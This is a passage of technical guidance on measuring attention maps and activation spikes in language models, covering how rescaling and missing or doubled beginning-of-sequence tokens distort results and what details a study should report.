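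Some researchers delete the first column of an attention map and rescale the rest so that the other tokens become visible. This can make an idle head look decisive. Suppose a head gives 99% of its attention to the first token and 0.6% to a name. After rescaling, the name appears to receive 60%. Any such map should include the share of attention that went to the first token.

### Prompt format

Omitting the BOS token can move the spikes to other tokens. It can also remove them and leave the model barely working, as in Gemma-7B. A study's measurements and results therefore depend on whether the token is included.

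The opposite mistake is to add the beginning-of-sequence token twice. Unsloth's guide to running these models, *Gemma 3*, warns that llama.cpp and other programs insert the token automatically, so users shouldn't also type it into the prompt. In a model like LLaMA, both copies then develop spikes, and a rule that excludes only the first position leaves the second copy in the data.

Excluding BOS tokens by name can fail too, because researchers often cut long documents into pieces, and only the first piece may start with BOS. In LLaMA-2-7B, each later piece then has a spike on its first token. Checking the size of the hidden states catches all of these cases. Printing the token IDs that reach the model takes one line of code and reveals a missing or doubled BOS.

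### What a study should report

- **BOS setting:** whether each text, including each piece of a longer one, started with BOS, and whether a chat template or program added it.
- **Precision:** the number formats of the weights, activations and cache, the format used inside normalization, and how many tokens shared a scale.
- **Positions excluded:** which tokens the analysis left out, and whether the rule used position, token identity or size.
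- **Layers:** which layers the study measured, whether the count starts at zero or one, and where the step-up and step-down layers are.
- **Spike dimensions:** whether the study kept, removed or standardized them, and which tokens supplied the statistics.
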